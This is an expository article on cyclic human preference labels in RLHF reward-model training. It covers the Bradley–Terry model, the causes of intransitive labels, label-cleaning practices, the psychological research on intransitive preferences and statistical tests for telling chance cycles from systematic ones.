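# Cyclic human preference labels in reward-model training, and what removing them does

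## How pairwise judgements become a reward, and what a cycle is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down what makes an answer good, as with a clear explanation or a tactful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside methods that check answers automatically in fields such as mathematics.

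The reward model gives each answer a single score, but such scores cannot always match human judgements. Annotators may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a cycle. No set of scores for the three answers agrees with all three judgements. Developers commonly outvote, reverse or delete some of the conflicting labels. This can repair or damage the reward model, depending on what caused the conflict.

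### Collecting the labels

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt (the user's question or request) is better. Annotators, the people who give these labels, are often contractors who work from written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and had them compare answers to about 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

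Some interfaces let annotators grade how strongly they prefer an answer, for example on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers usually discard the grade before training and keep only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that answer to the other, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong.

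These triples record judgements that people make under instructions, under time pressure and against a cultural background, so they are not ground truth in the way that the answer to a sum is. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

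### From labels to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and takes the probability that an annotator prefers A to B to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73%, and with a gap of two points it is about 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0.

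Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For each label the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. The loss is then 0.31 for a label that prefers A and 1.31 for a label that prefers B. Each label pushes the gap in its own direction, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the other choice. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the pushes cancel when the gap is almost exactly 1, because 73 pushes of 0.27 toward A then balance 27 pushes of 0.73 toward B. When the model can set the gap freely, the gap settles where the predicted probability of A matches the share of labels that prefer A, so the 27 labels for B also affect its size.

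In practice, the reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of text. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the procedure amounts to logistic regression on score differences, with a large neural network supplying the scores. Because the same network scores answers to every prompt, it also scores answers that no annotator has seen, and the labels constrain those scores only loosely.

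### From scores to a trained language model

The language model now generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drive the language model towards whatever strange text happens to score best, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the combined goal as

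$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

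$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

At the optimum, a one-point score gap between two answers multiplies the odds of the better-scoring one by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that is a factor of about 7, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a modest majority among annotators can still become near-certainty in the finished model. Anything that widens a score gap during data preparation may therefore have a large effect on that model.

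Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Cycles are still a problem, because the loss in direct preference optimization also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### What a cycle is

Take three answers to one prompt and three labels: A over B, B over C, C over A. For a set of scores to reproduce these labels, it would have to satisfy

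- $r_A > r_B$, because of A over B;
- $r_B > r_C$, because of B over C, and therefore $r_A > r_C$;
- $r_C > r_A$, because of C over A, which contradicts the line above.

The same argument works for four or more answers. It doesn't use the logistic function, so replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula does not help as long as each answer gets one number and the preferred answer must get the higher one.

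Researchers call this situation intransitive, and unfortunately they use the word for at least three different things.

When each pair of answers is compared only once, the labels can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the probability of each label and not the label itself. If three answers are equally good and annotators in effect toss a coin, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle occurs a quarter of the time even though Bradley–Terry is exactly right.

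Choice probabilities can also be cyclic. If annotators repeat each comparison many times, A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, each more than half the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry rules this pattern out. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can always rank the more often preferred answer higher if and only if the majority preferences are transitive, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. If the probabilities describe a group of three or more annotators, they can be cyclic even when no individual annotator's preferences are.

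The Bradley–Terry model also constrains choice probabilities beyond ruling out cycles. Under the model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A has to beat C about 84% of the time. If A were measured to beat C only 60% of the time, there would be no cycle, but the model would still be wrong.

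A person also has settled preferences, the ones she would stand by after thinking it over. These matter because the usual justification for putting preferences on a single scale is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity, one utility function can represent them. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms holds for preference data: people's preferences drift while they label, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can become intransitive when the comparison is complex. He also recalls the economist Amartya Sen's point that a choice is not the same as a preference, so an annotator who clicks on C at the end of a long shift does not necessarily prefer it.

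These meanings are easy to confuse. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), for instance, defines intransitivity as a property of a preference relation over three options, but tests for it in comparisons made by Llama 3 models acting as AI judges (language models that compare answers in place of people). A cycle in those comparisons might reflect a stable cyclic tendency in the judge, or a near-tie that the judge happened to call the wrong way. Telling these apart takes repeated comparisons. If a person's settled preferences really are cyclic, the three labels that form the cycle may all be accurate.

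### When a cycle can show up at all

A cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, and annotators must compare enough pairs of them to form a loop. With three answers, that means all three pairs. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the results cannot contradict each other.

Many preference datasets never meet this condition. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset with 10,681 prompts and exactly two answers to each. (An earlier version had four, but the team reduced the number to help annotators concentrate.) The dataset therefore contains no cycles within a prompt, whatever its annotators think. But the same contradiction can arise across prompts. Suppose people prefer brief answers to thorough ones, thorough to chatty, and chatty to brief, and each comparison comes from a different prompt. A reward model trained to assign one value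 to each style across all prompts cannot satisfy all three preferences.

Ranking interfaces exclude cycles within a single ranking by design, because the pairs taken from a ranking always agree with it. Ouyang and colleagues asked each annotator to rank between four and nine answers, then split each ranking into every possible pair, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. This is an efficient way to collect labels, and *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) presents it as the typical one. An annotator who judged the 36 pairs separately might have decided some of them differently, but a ranking can't record this. A cycle can appear only when several people rank the same answers and a developer pools their pairs.

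Pairs that developers derive from numerical ratings cannot form cycles either, so a dataset can look more informative about cycles than it is. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) offers 1.3 million human preference labels on about 300,000 questions, more than four per question on average. Nearly all of the labels come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments that treats comment A as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still has the higher vote score. These labels cannot form a cycle because each comment has a single score. A tie button also hides some cycles, since an annotator who would otherwise have guessed, and perhaps completed a cycle, can decline to choose.

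Cyclic preference data are so scarce that researchers who wanted them have had to build them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) used UltraFeedback, where an AI judge had rated answers on several criteria, and switched criterion from one comparison to the next, so that A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and so on until the cycle closes. This produced four test sets of 216 to 363 cases each. Such data are useful for checking whether a method can represent a cycle, but they don't show how often people produce one. Commercial datasets might, but outsiders can't inspect them. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data together with the collection methods.

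### What developers do about conflicting labels

Cleaning is the removal, reversal or outvoting of labels that a developer judges unreliable, before training starts. It covers four main operations:

- In majority voting, several annotators label the same pair and the developer keeps only the label that most of them gave. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe this as standard practice.
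- Some developers drop contested pairs, those on which annotators are substantially divided.
- Flipping reverses a label that looks wrong, so that the rejected answer becomes the chosen one.
- Where there are enough comparisons to form cycles, a developer can delete the labels that close them.

Of the four methods, only the deletion of cycle-closing labels looks for cycles directly. Majority voting can even create a cycle where no individual annotator had one. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which works on the verdicts of AI judges, represents each answer as a point and each verdict as an arrow from the better answer to the worse. It aims to remove every cycle while keeping as many arrows as possible. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it quickly in general. The justification for the method is that an arrow that contradicts the true ranking tends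 to close many cycles, while a correct arrow closes few. This is reasonable if a true ranking exists. *ELSPR* (2025) applies a similar graph method to the training data of AI judges, although according to its appendix, a consistent ranking may not be possible when each answer has a different strength.

HelpSteer2 is the best-documented case with human annotators. At least three people scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two more scored it if the first scores differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues then kept the three annotations that agreed best. Their contractor removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped the samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. Across all stages, roughly half of the annotations were removed. The last deletion raised measured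 agreement on helpfulness (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement) from 0.706 to 0.791, as expected, because it removed the samples on which people disagreed most.

Wang and colleagues chose the two-point threshold as a compromise, because annotators can differ due to "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" as well as misunderstandings of the task. To study disagreement, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on HelpSteer2, had to use the unfiltered annotations, because the public release left out the samples on which annotators disagreed most.

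Some of the labels that cleaning removes are mistakes, made when annotators misread answers, get tired or press the wrong button. But a label can also be outvoted, or close a cycle, because the annotator wanted something different from the answer than other annotators did. The two cases look identical in the dataset, so all four operations can remove real preferences along with errors.

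## Where cycles come from

The labels A over B, B over C and C over A can arise in several ways. One annotator may have guessed, or used a method of choosing that produces cycles. Or three annotators with different preferences may have judged one pair each, all of them quite sure of their choice.

### Near-ties and variable judgement

An annotator who compares the same two answers twice may choose differently the second time, especially if the answers are close in quality. A chance cycle is one produced only by this kind of variation, in labels that have a single underlying ranking.

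The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often this happens. If annotators judge the three pairs independently, the probability that the labels form a cycle is

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \frac{2\,e^{r_A+r_B+r_C}}{(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+e^{r_C})(e^{r_A}+e^{r_C})}.$$

If A, B and C have equal scores, the probability of a cycle is 25%. It falls to about 13% if A scores one point above B and B one point above C, and to about 3% if those gaps are two points. The formula has a factor of 2 because a cycle can run in two directions, which are equally likely under Bradley–Terry whatever the scores are. Chance cycles should therefore be equally common in both directions, and statistical tests can use this.

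Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes an experiment consistent with this account. The sociologist Arnold Rose, who published it in 1957, showed 74 students every possible pair from a list of 13 crimes and asked which crime was more serious. He repeated the experiment two months later. The students produced 341 cyclic patterns the first time and 336 the second, and only three students produced none. But more than 90% of the cycles from the first round did not recur in the second. Those that did recur involved crimes that the students had placed very close together in an earlier ranking. Rose attributed the cycles that disappeared to carelessness and the ones that recurred to indifference, since the students could not declare a tie.

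The few cycles that recurred are weak evidence against his view. If three crimes are exactly tied and a student guesses, any particular cycle has a one-in-eight chance of recurring. The students also weren't guessing all the time. Thirteen crimes form 286 groups of three, so pure guessing would have produced about 70 three-way cycles per student, but the students averaged fewer than five.

Chance can explain almost any number of cycles if one assumes enough error. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) mention a study by Sopher and Gigliotti that attributed all of its cycles to mistakes, which required assuming error rates above 25%. When people choose one option about half the time, it is no longer helpful to call their other choices mistakes.

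A chance cycle gives a developer no reason to doubt that a single ranking fits the answers. It does suggest that the answers are close in quality, because cycles are much more common among near-equal answers than among answers that differ clearly, but the direction of the cycle is noise.

### One person weighing several qualities

Suppose an annotator cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and three answers compare as follows:

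| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose a labeler compares answers A, B and C on accuracy, brevity and clarity, and prefers whichever answer in a pair is better on more of these qualities. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Her labels form a cycle even though she made no mistake and applied the same rule every time. If she labels the pairs again, the cycle will recur in the same direction, so it is a systematic cycle.

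The mathematician Kenneth May proposed this explanation in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). He argued that we should expect circular preferences when people choose by many criteria, and that utility theory cannot then describe their preferences even approximately. He tested the idea on 62 college students. According to Moscati, he described three imaginary marriage partners whose intelligence, beauty and wealth followed exactly the pattern in the table, and the students chose between two of them at a time. Seventeen students (27%) produced a cycle.

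That is close to the 25% that coin-tossing would give, so the number alone proves little. But coin-tossing would split the cycles roughly evenly between the two directions, and all 17 ran in the direction May's rule predicts. The probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 130,000. Some economists later objected that May had not let his students declare a tie, but indifferent students would have no reason to favor one direction.

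May's students may not be typical, since he designed the partners to be perfectly balanced. In a later experiment, reported in *Transitive Mate Preferences*, people chose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. Models that exclude cyclic preferences explained the choices better overall than models that allow them.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied a rule that can produce a cycle with only two qualities. Suppose an annotator scores answer A 70 for accuracy, B 75 and C 80, and that A is the shortest and C the longest. She knows her scores are rough, so when two answers differ by less than 8 points, she picks the shorter one. She then prefers A to B and B to C, because each pair differs by only 5 points. But A and C differ by 10 points, so she prefers the more accurate C to A.

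Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, thought such a rule was especially appealing when the more important quality is hard to measure. He also described a man buying a car for $2,089. The salesman offers him power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, and each seems worth its price. The buyer ends up with a car for $2,593 and realises he would rather have the basic model than pay $504 for the extras.

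Both rules are extreme cases of something more general. Let $u_i(x)$ stand for how good answer $x$ is on quality $i$. In Tversky's model, a person compares two answers one quality at a time, gives each difference a weight, and prefers $x$ to $y$ when the weights add up in its favour:

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) > 0.$$

The function $\phi_i$ converts a difference in quality $i$ into a weight. In May's rule every advantage counts as one, whatever its size. In the threshold rule a small difference in accuracy counts as nothing. Tversky proved that with three or more qualities the preferences are free of cycles only if every $\phi_i$ is linear, so that a difference twice as large counts twice as much. The formula then amounts to adding up a total score for each answer and comparing the totals. Any other weights produce a cycle somewhere, although it may involve answers that nobody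 compares.

The way a task presents the options probably matters too. Tversky expected people to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time, and to compare the options quality by quality when they see the qualities one at a time. If he is right, a labelling form that asks about accuracy, clarity and brevity in turn before asking for an overall preference would encourage the kind of comparison that produces cycles.

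In the threshold example, each of the three labels is informative. A over B and B over C show that the annotator values brevity when accuracy is similar. C over A shows that she still cares about accuracy when the gap is large. If a developer deletes C over A to break the cycle, the remaining labels rank A, the least accurate answer, first, although she preferred C, the most accurate, when she compared the two directly. But the threshold is a shortcut, and she might revise one of her choices if shown the cycle. Tversky cites evidence that people tend to do so.

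### A group of people with consistent rankings

The same table can also describe a group of annotators in which a third care only about accuracy, a third only about clarity and a third only about brevity. Each annotator's ranking is then one row of the table and contains no cycle. The accuracy and brevity groups prefer A to B, so two thirds of the annotators do. Two thirds also prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described the paradox in 1785.

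No reward can agree with all three majorities, by the theorem from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* mentioned in the previous section. If there are no Condorcet cycles or exact ties, a reward that agrees with every majority always exists, because one answer must beat all the others. That answer gets the highest score, the answer that beats all the remaining ones gets the next highest, and so on. The paper also shows that any longer Condorcet cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so a search for cycles only needs to check groups of three.

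How common are Condorcet cycles? The paper assumes that each annotator independently draws a strict ranking of all $n$ answers. If every ranking is equally likely, and there are at least three annotators and three answers, then

$$P(\text{at least one Condorcet cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. As the number of answers grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain. The same bound holds in the Luce model, where some answers are more popular than others. There each answer has a positive weight $\lambda$, and an annotator picks her favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks her second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, and the constants then depend on these limits and on the number of annotators.

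With only three answers, cycles are much rarer. In a simulation, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produced a cycle. Three annotators who each pick a ranking at random produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%.

The paper's theorems do not quite support its conclusion that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. They concern at least one cycle among a large number of answers, and annotators seldom compare more than a handful per prompt. A bigger problem is that under the Luce model, the share of the whole population that ranks answer $i$ above answer $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores $\log \lambda_i$ and $\log \lambda_j$. The population therefore has no Condorcet cycle. The cycles in the theorems arise because a small panel of annotators happens to differ from the population,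 and for any fixed set of answers with unequal weights $\lambda_i$, they disappear as the panel grows.

In the example with three equal groups, a larger panel would only confirm the cycle. Every label is accurate, and the annotators disagree in a way that no single ranking can express. Deleting the labels for C over A would discard the preference of two thirds of the annotators. There can still be a clear best answer despite a Condorcet cycle, since a fourth answer may beat all three.

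### Different annotators on different pairs

Developers often send different pairs to different people. This can produce cycles even if there is no Condorcet cycle and nobody makes a mistake.

Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. For each pair, an annotator drawn independently at random gives the label. If annotators from the first group compare A with B and B with C, and one from the second group compares A with C, the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A. This happens one time in eight. Swapping the groups gives the opposite cycle, also one time in eight, so the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time.

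This is the same rate as for annotators who toss coins, and one label per pair is not enough to tell the two situations apart. Doing so requires asking the same annotators about the same pairs again, because members of a camp would repeat their answers while coin-tossers would change some of theirs.

The camps need not be equal in size. If a share $p$ of the annotators is in one camp, the probability of a cycle is $p(1-p)$, which is 16% for an 80–20 split and 9% for a 90–10 split. The majority's preferred answer wins every comparison in the population, so a reward model could rank the answers as the majority does, but it could not reproduce the strength of the preferences. With a 70–30 split, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C each 70% of the time, whereas a Bradley–Terry model that fits the first two pairs would predict about 84% for the last.

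The direction of a cycle of this kind depends only on who labelled which pair. The cycle is not systematic, because a new random draw of annotators may produce the opposite cycle or none. It is not a chance cycle either, because no single ranking underlies the labels. It is useful for a developer to know that there are two camps of annotators, but only records of which annotator gave which label can show this.

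### Standards that shift between comparisons

A single annotator's choices can also form a cycle when they are pooled, as a group's can. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three places on campus. For each pair, she has a favourite that she chooses two thirds of the time: the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place closer to her classroom, so her ranking is consistent on any one day but changes from day to day.

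An annotator might do the same with the table of qualities. On Monday she judges answers by accuracy, on Tuesday by clarity and on Wednesday by brevity, perhaps because her employer keeps revising the instructions. If she judges each pair once, on a randomly chosen day, she produces a cycle one time in three. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is eight times as likely as its reverse. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* deliberately builds its cyclic test data this way.

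Shifting standards cannot explain every pattern, as the story's second adviser shows. He chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time. If he had a consistent ranking on each occasion, he could prefer C to A only on days when he also preferred B to A or C to B. Those days make up at most 10% plus 10% of the total, so he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, consistent but changing rankings require

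$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

The second adviser breaks this limit although his choices contain no cycle, while the first adviser's choices are cyclic and respect it.

When standards shift, each label may be accurate under the standard the annotator was using. How a developer should handle the cycle depends on why the standard changed. If the instructions were revised, the older labels reflect criteria that no longer apply. If annotators sensibly want brevity in one context and accuracy in another, all the labels are worth keeping, but the dataset needs to record the context.

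### The dispute over whether individuals are truly intransitive

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a person ever holds cyclic preferences at a single moment, as May's and Tversky's rules imply. Before 1969, researchers had run several experiments to look for people whose repeated choices were reliably cyclic, and had found none. Tversky thought they had tested too many options too few times, with no theory to predict where cycles would appear.

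Tversky designed five gambles around his threshold rule. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were easy to ignore. He screened 18 Harvard students and invited the eight whose choices already leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between each pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to disguise the repetition.

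Six of the eight students produced cycles. One student preferred the gamble with the larger prize in each neighbouring pair between 75% and 85% of the time. But between the two gambles at the ends of the series, 85% of his choices were for the one with the better chance of winning. Five students violated transitivity significantly by Tversky's statistical test. Tversky found similar results with 15 similarly screened students who chose between college applicants.

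Most of the students said that people's preferences are and should be transitive. One student, shown that his own choices among the applicants formed cycles, said he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when Tversky explained the threshold rule to him, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky's statistical analysis was wrong because the standard test he used does not apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities, such as "more than half the time". In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis with the correct distribution, and only one of the violations remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found that most researchers had never noticed the correction. They counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

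Regenwetter and colleagues also objected to Tversky's definition of a preference. He counted a student as preferring whichever gamble the student chose more than half the time, but the campus adviser's preferences are also cyclic by that definition. They instead used the limit described above to test whether a person's choices could come from consistent rankings that vary over time. In Tversky's data, six of the eight students exceeded that limit, but only one by more than chance would explain.

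They then applied the test to 107 sets of choices pooled across people, mostly from earlier studies. Twelve exceeded the limit, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the limit significantly, both from the same student. The test was sensitive enough to reject about three quarters of simulated data that broke the limit. In an earlier animal study that they reanalysed, however, four of twelve gray jays violated it.

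Other researchers have also had trouble reproducing Tversky's result. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that in several newer studies, few people chose as the threshold rule predicts.

Birnbaum (2020) also criticizes the reanalysis. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, he argues that such tests cannot properly separate transitive from intransitive preferences when preferences vary over time. For example, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the rest of the time. She would choose each option 50% of the time in every pair, so she would pass the test even though her preferences are always cyclic.

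Birnbaum was reanalysing an experiment in which people might cycle for a different reason. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles for which "more likely to pay more" is itself a cyclic relation. To see how this is possible, take three gambles with three equally likely prizes each:

- Gamble A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- Gamble B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- Gamble C pays $3, $5 or $7.

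A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B more than C in five, and C more than A in five. Anyone who always picks the likelier winner will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though all three gambles pay $5 on average. Butler and Pogrebna tested 11 such sets of gambles with 100 participants and reported evidence of cycles. Butler (2020) wrote in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that Birnbaum's own method generally supported that evidence.

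The evidence suggests that some people have truly cyclic preferences under carefully designed conditions, but that such preferences are uncommon. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students choosing between gambles. Language model answers differ in more ways than gambles, which vary only in prize and probability, so Tversky's theorem allows cycles among them under more conditions. These experiments don't show how often such cycles occur.

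Much of this dispute makes no difference to a reward model. The campus adviser never holds a cyclic preference, but no single score per place can match her choices, and the same would be true if she followed May's rule. The distinction matters to a developer deciding what to record, which would be the context of each judgement in the adviser's case and the separate qualities of each answer under May's rule. Finding out which case applies takes far more repetition than most labelling budgets allow. To separate errors from preferences in single individuals, Birnbaum (2021) presented every choice 60 times in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*.

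## How to tell a chance cycle from a systematic one

A developer can't tell from a single cycle whether it arose by chance or is systematic. To find out, they need to know how many cycles chance alone produces and how people label the same pairs a second time.

### How many cycles to expect from chance

The 25% chance of a cycle among three equally good answers rises quickly when there are more of them. With four answers there are six pairs, and so 64 possible sets of labels, of which only 24 agree with a ranking. The other 40, or 62.5%, contain at least one cycle. For $n$ equally good answers the probability is

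$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) = 1 - \frac{n!}{2^{n(n-1)/2}},$$

because each of the $n!$ rankings matches exactly one set of labels. This gives 88% for five answers and more than 99.99% for nine.

Differences in quality reduce the number of cycles, but slowly. Three answers with scores of 1, 0 and −1 still form a cycle 12.7% of the time, so if one in eight groups of three answers is cyclic, that alone doesn't show more than noise. Only a rate above 25% would be evidence of systematic cycles, because three answers with equal scores form a cycle 25% of the time and no other scores produce more.

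Letting annotators choose "tie" changes how often they produce cycles by chance. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes checking annotators' consistency by looking for intransitive judgements, which is cheaper than asking them to label everything twice. If an annotator picks at random between "first", "second" and "tie" for three pairs, only 13 of the 27 possible results are transitive, compared with six of eight without ties. Only two of the 14 intransitive results are cycles. In the other 12, for example, the annotator might call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and still prefer A to C. A tie option therefore makes chance cycles rarer but other inconsistencies more common.

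Amidei also warns that the measure works less well for vague criteria such as overall quality, because an annotator may look at a different aspect of the answers in each comparison. Developers often ask annotators to judge overall quality.

### Counting circular triads

The usual way to count cycles comes from the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, who used it in 1940 to measure how reliable a judge was. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to AI judges. A circular triad is a group of three answers whose labels form a cycle. In any other group of three, exactly one answer beats both of the others. One can therefore count the groups without a cycle from the number of wins $s_i$ of each answer, and subtract them from the total:

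$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

Suppose five answers win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. They form ten groups of three, and 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 of these have a clear winner, which leaves three circular triads. The largest possible number is $n(n^2-1)/24$ if $n$ is odd and $n(n^2-4)/24$ if it is even, so five answers can have at most five. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is

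$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}},$$

which is 0.4 here. A value of 1 means that there are no cycles, and 0 means that there are as many as possible.

If an annotator guesses by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triads are circular on average, which gives an average coefficient of 0.75 with three answers, 0.5 with four or five, and 0.3 with nine. The 0.4 in the example is therefore slightly worse than guessing, and coefficients for different numbers of answers are not directly comparable. A developer can also estimate the coefficient when annotators have labelled only a random selection of the pairs, but labelling half of the pairs completes only about an eighth of the triads.

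The count also does not always rise as preferences move further from a transitive pattern, as Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. More importantly, it measures consistency within one set of labels, not whether a second set would look the same. Pokharel and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary judges. One picks a random ranking each time and labels every pair to match it, so she never produces a cycle even though her rankings are worthless. The other produces the same cycles every time.

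Real AI judges also differ in how often they produce cycles and how stable their rankings are from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models decide which of two people should have priority for homelessness services or in an emergency department. The Llama model produced the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most stable.

### Direction is more informative than frequency

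To see why the two directions of a cycle are equally likely under the Bradley–Terry model, divide the probability of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A by the probability of its reverse:

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A)}{P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)} = e^{(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A)} = e^0 = 1.$$

Each fraction $P(A \succ B)/P(B \succ A)$ is the odds of one preference, which Bradley–Terry sets to $e^{r_A - r_B}$. When we multiply the odds around the loop, each score appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel and the product is 1. This product rule holds for any three scores, provided that annotators judge the pairs independently.

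With the three equal groups of annotators who care about accuracy, clarity and brevity, the labels form a cycle 33% of the time if a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. That is not much more than the 25% for three tied answers, but the cycles run in the majority's direction eight times as often as in the opposite direction.

The direction of the cycles also takes far fewer labels to establish than their rate. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the three groups with a test at the usual 5% significance level. She would need more than 200 labels for each of the three pairs to tell a cycle rate of 33% from one of 25%, but about 40 per pair to show that the cycles favour one direction. Testing whether the three log-odds sum to zero, as they do under Bradley–Terry, would take only about 25 per pair, because it also uses the labels that did not form a cycle.

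Even 25 labels per pair is beyond most budgets, but if there are many prompts, two independent rounds of labels can be enough. The developer looks at the triads that were cyclic in both rounds. Under Bradley–Terry, as many should have reversed direction as kept it. With three equal groups, about four times as many would keep their direction as reverse it. One round is not enough unless a theory predicts the direction in advance, as May's did for his imaginary marriage partners. Otherwise, cycles on different prompts have no common direction, because which answer is called A is arbitrary.

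An uneven split between the two cycle directions shows that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but not that the majority preferences are cyclic. For example, if 70% of annotators share one ranking and the other 30% hold the exact opposite ranking, there is no Condorcet cycle. But when different people label different pairs, 70% of the resulting cycles go in the same direction.

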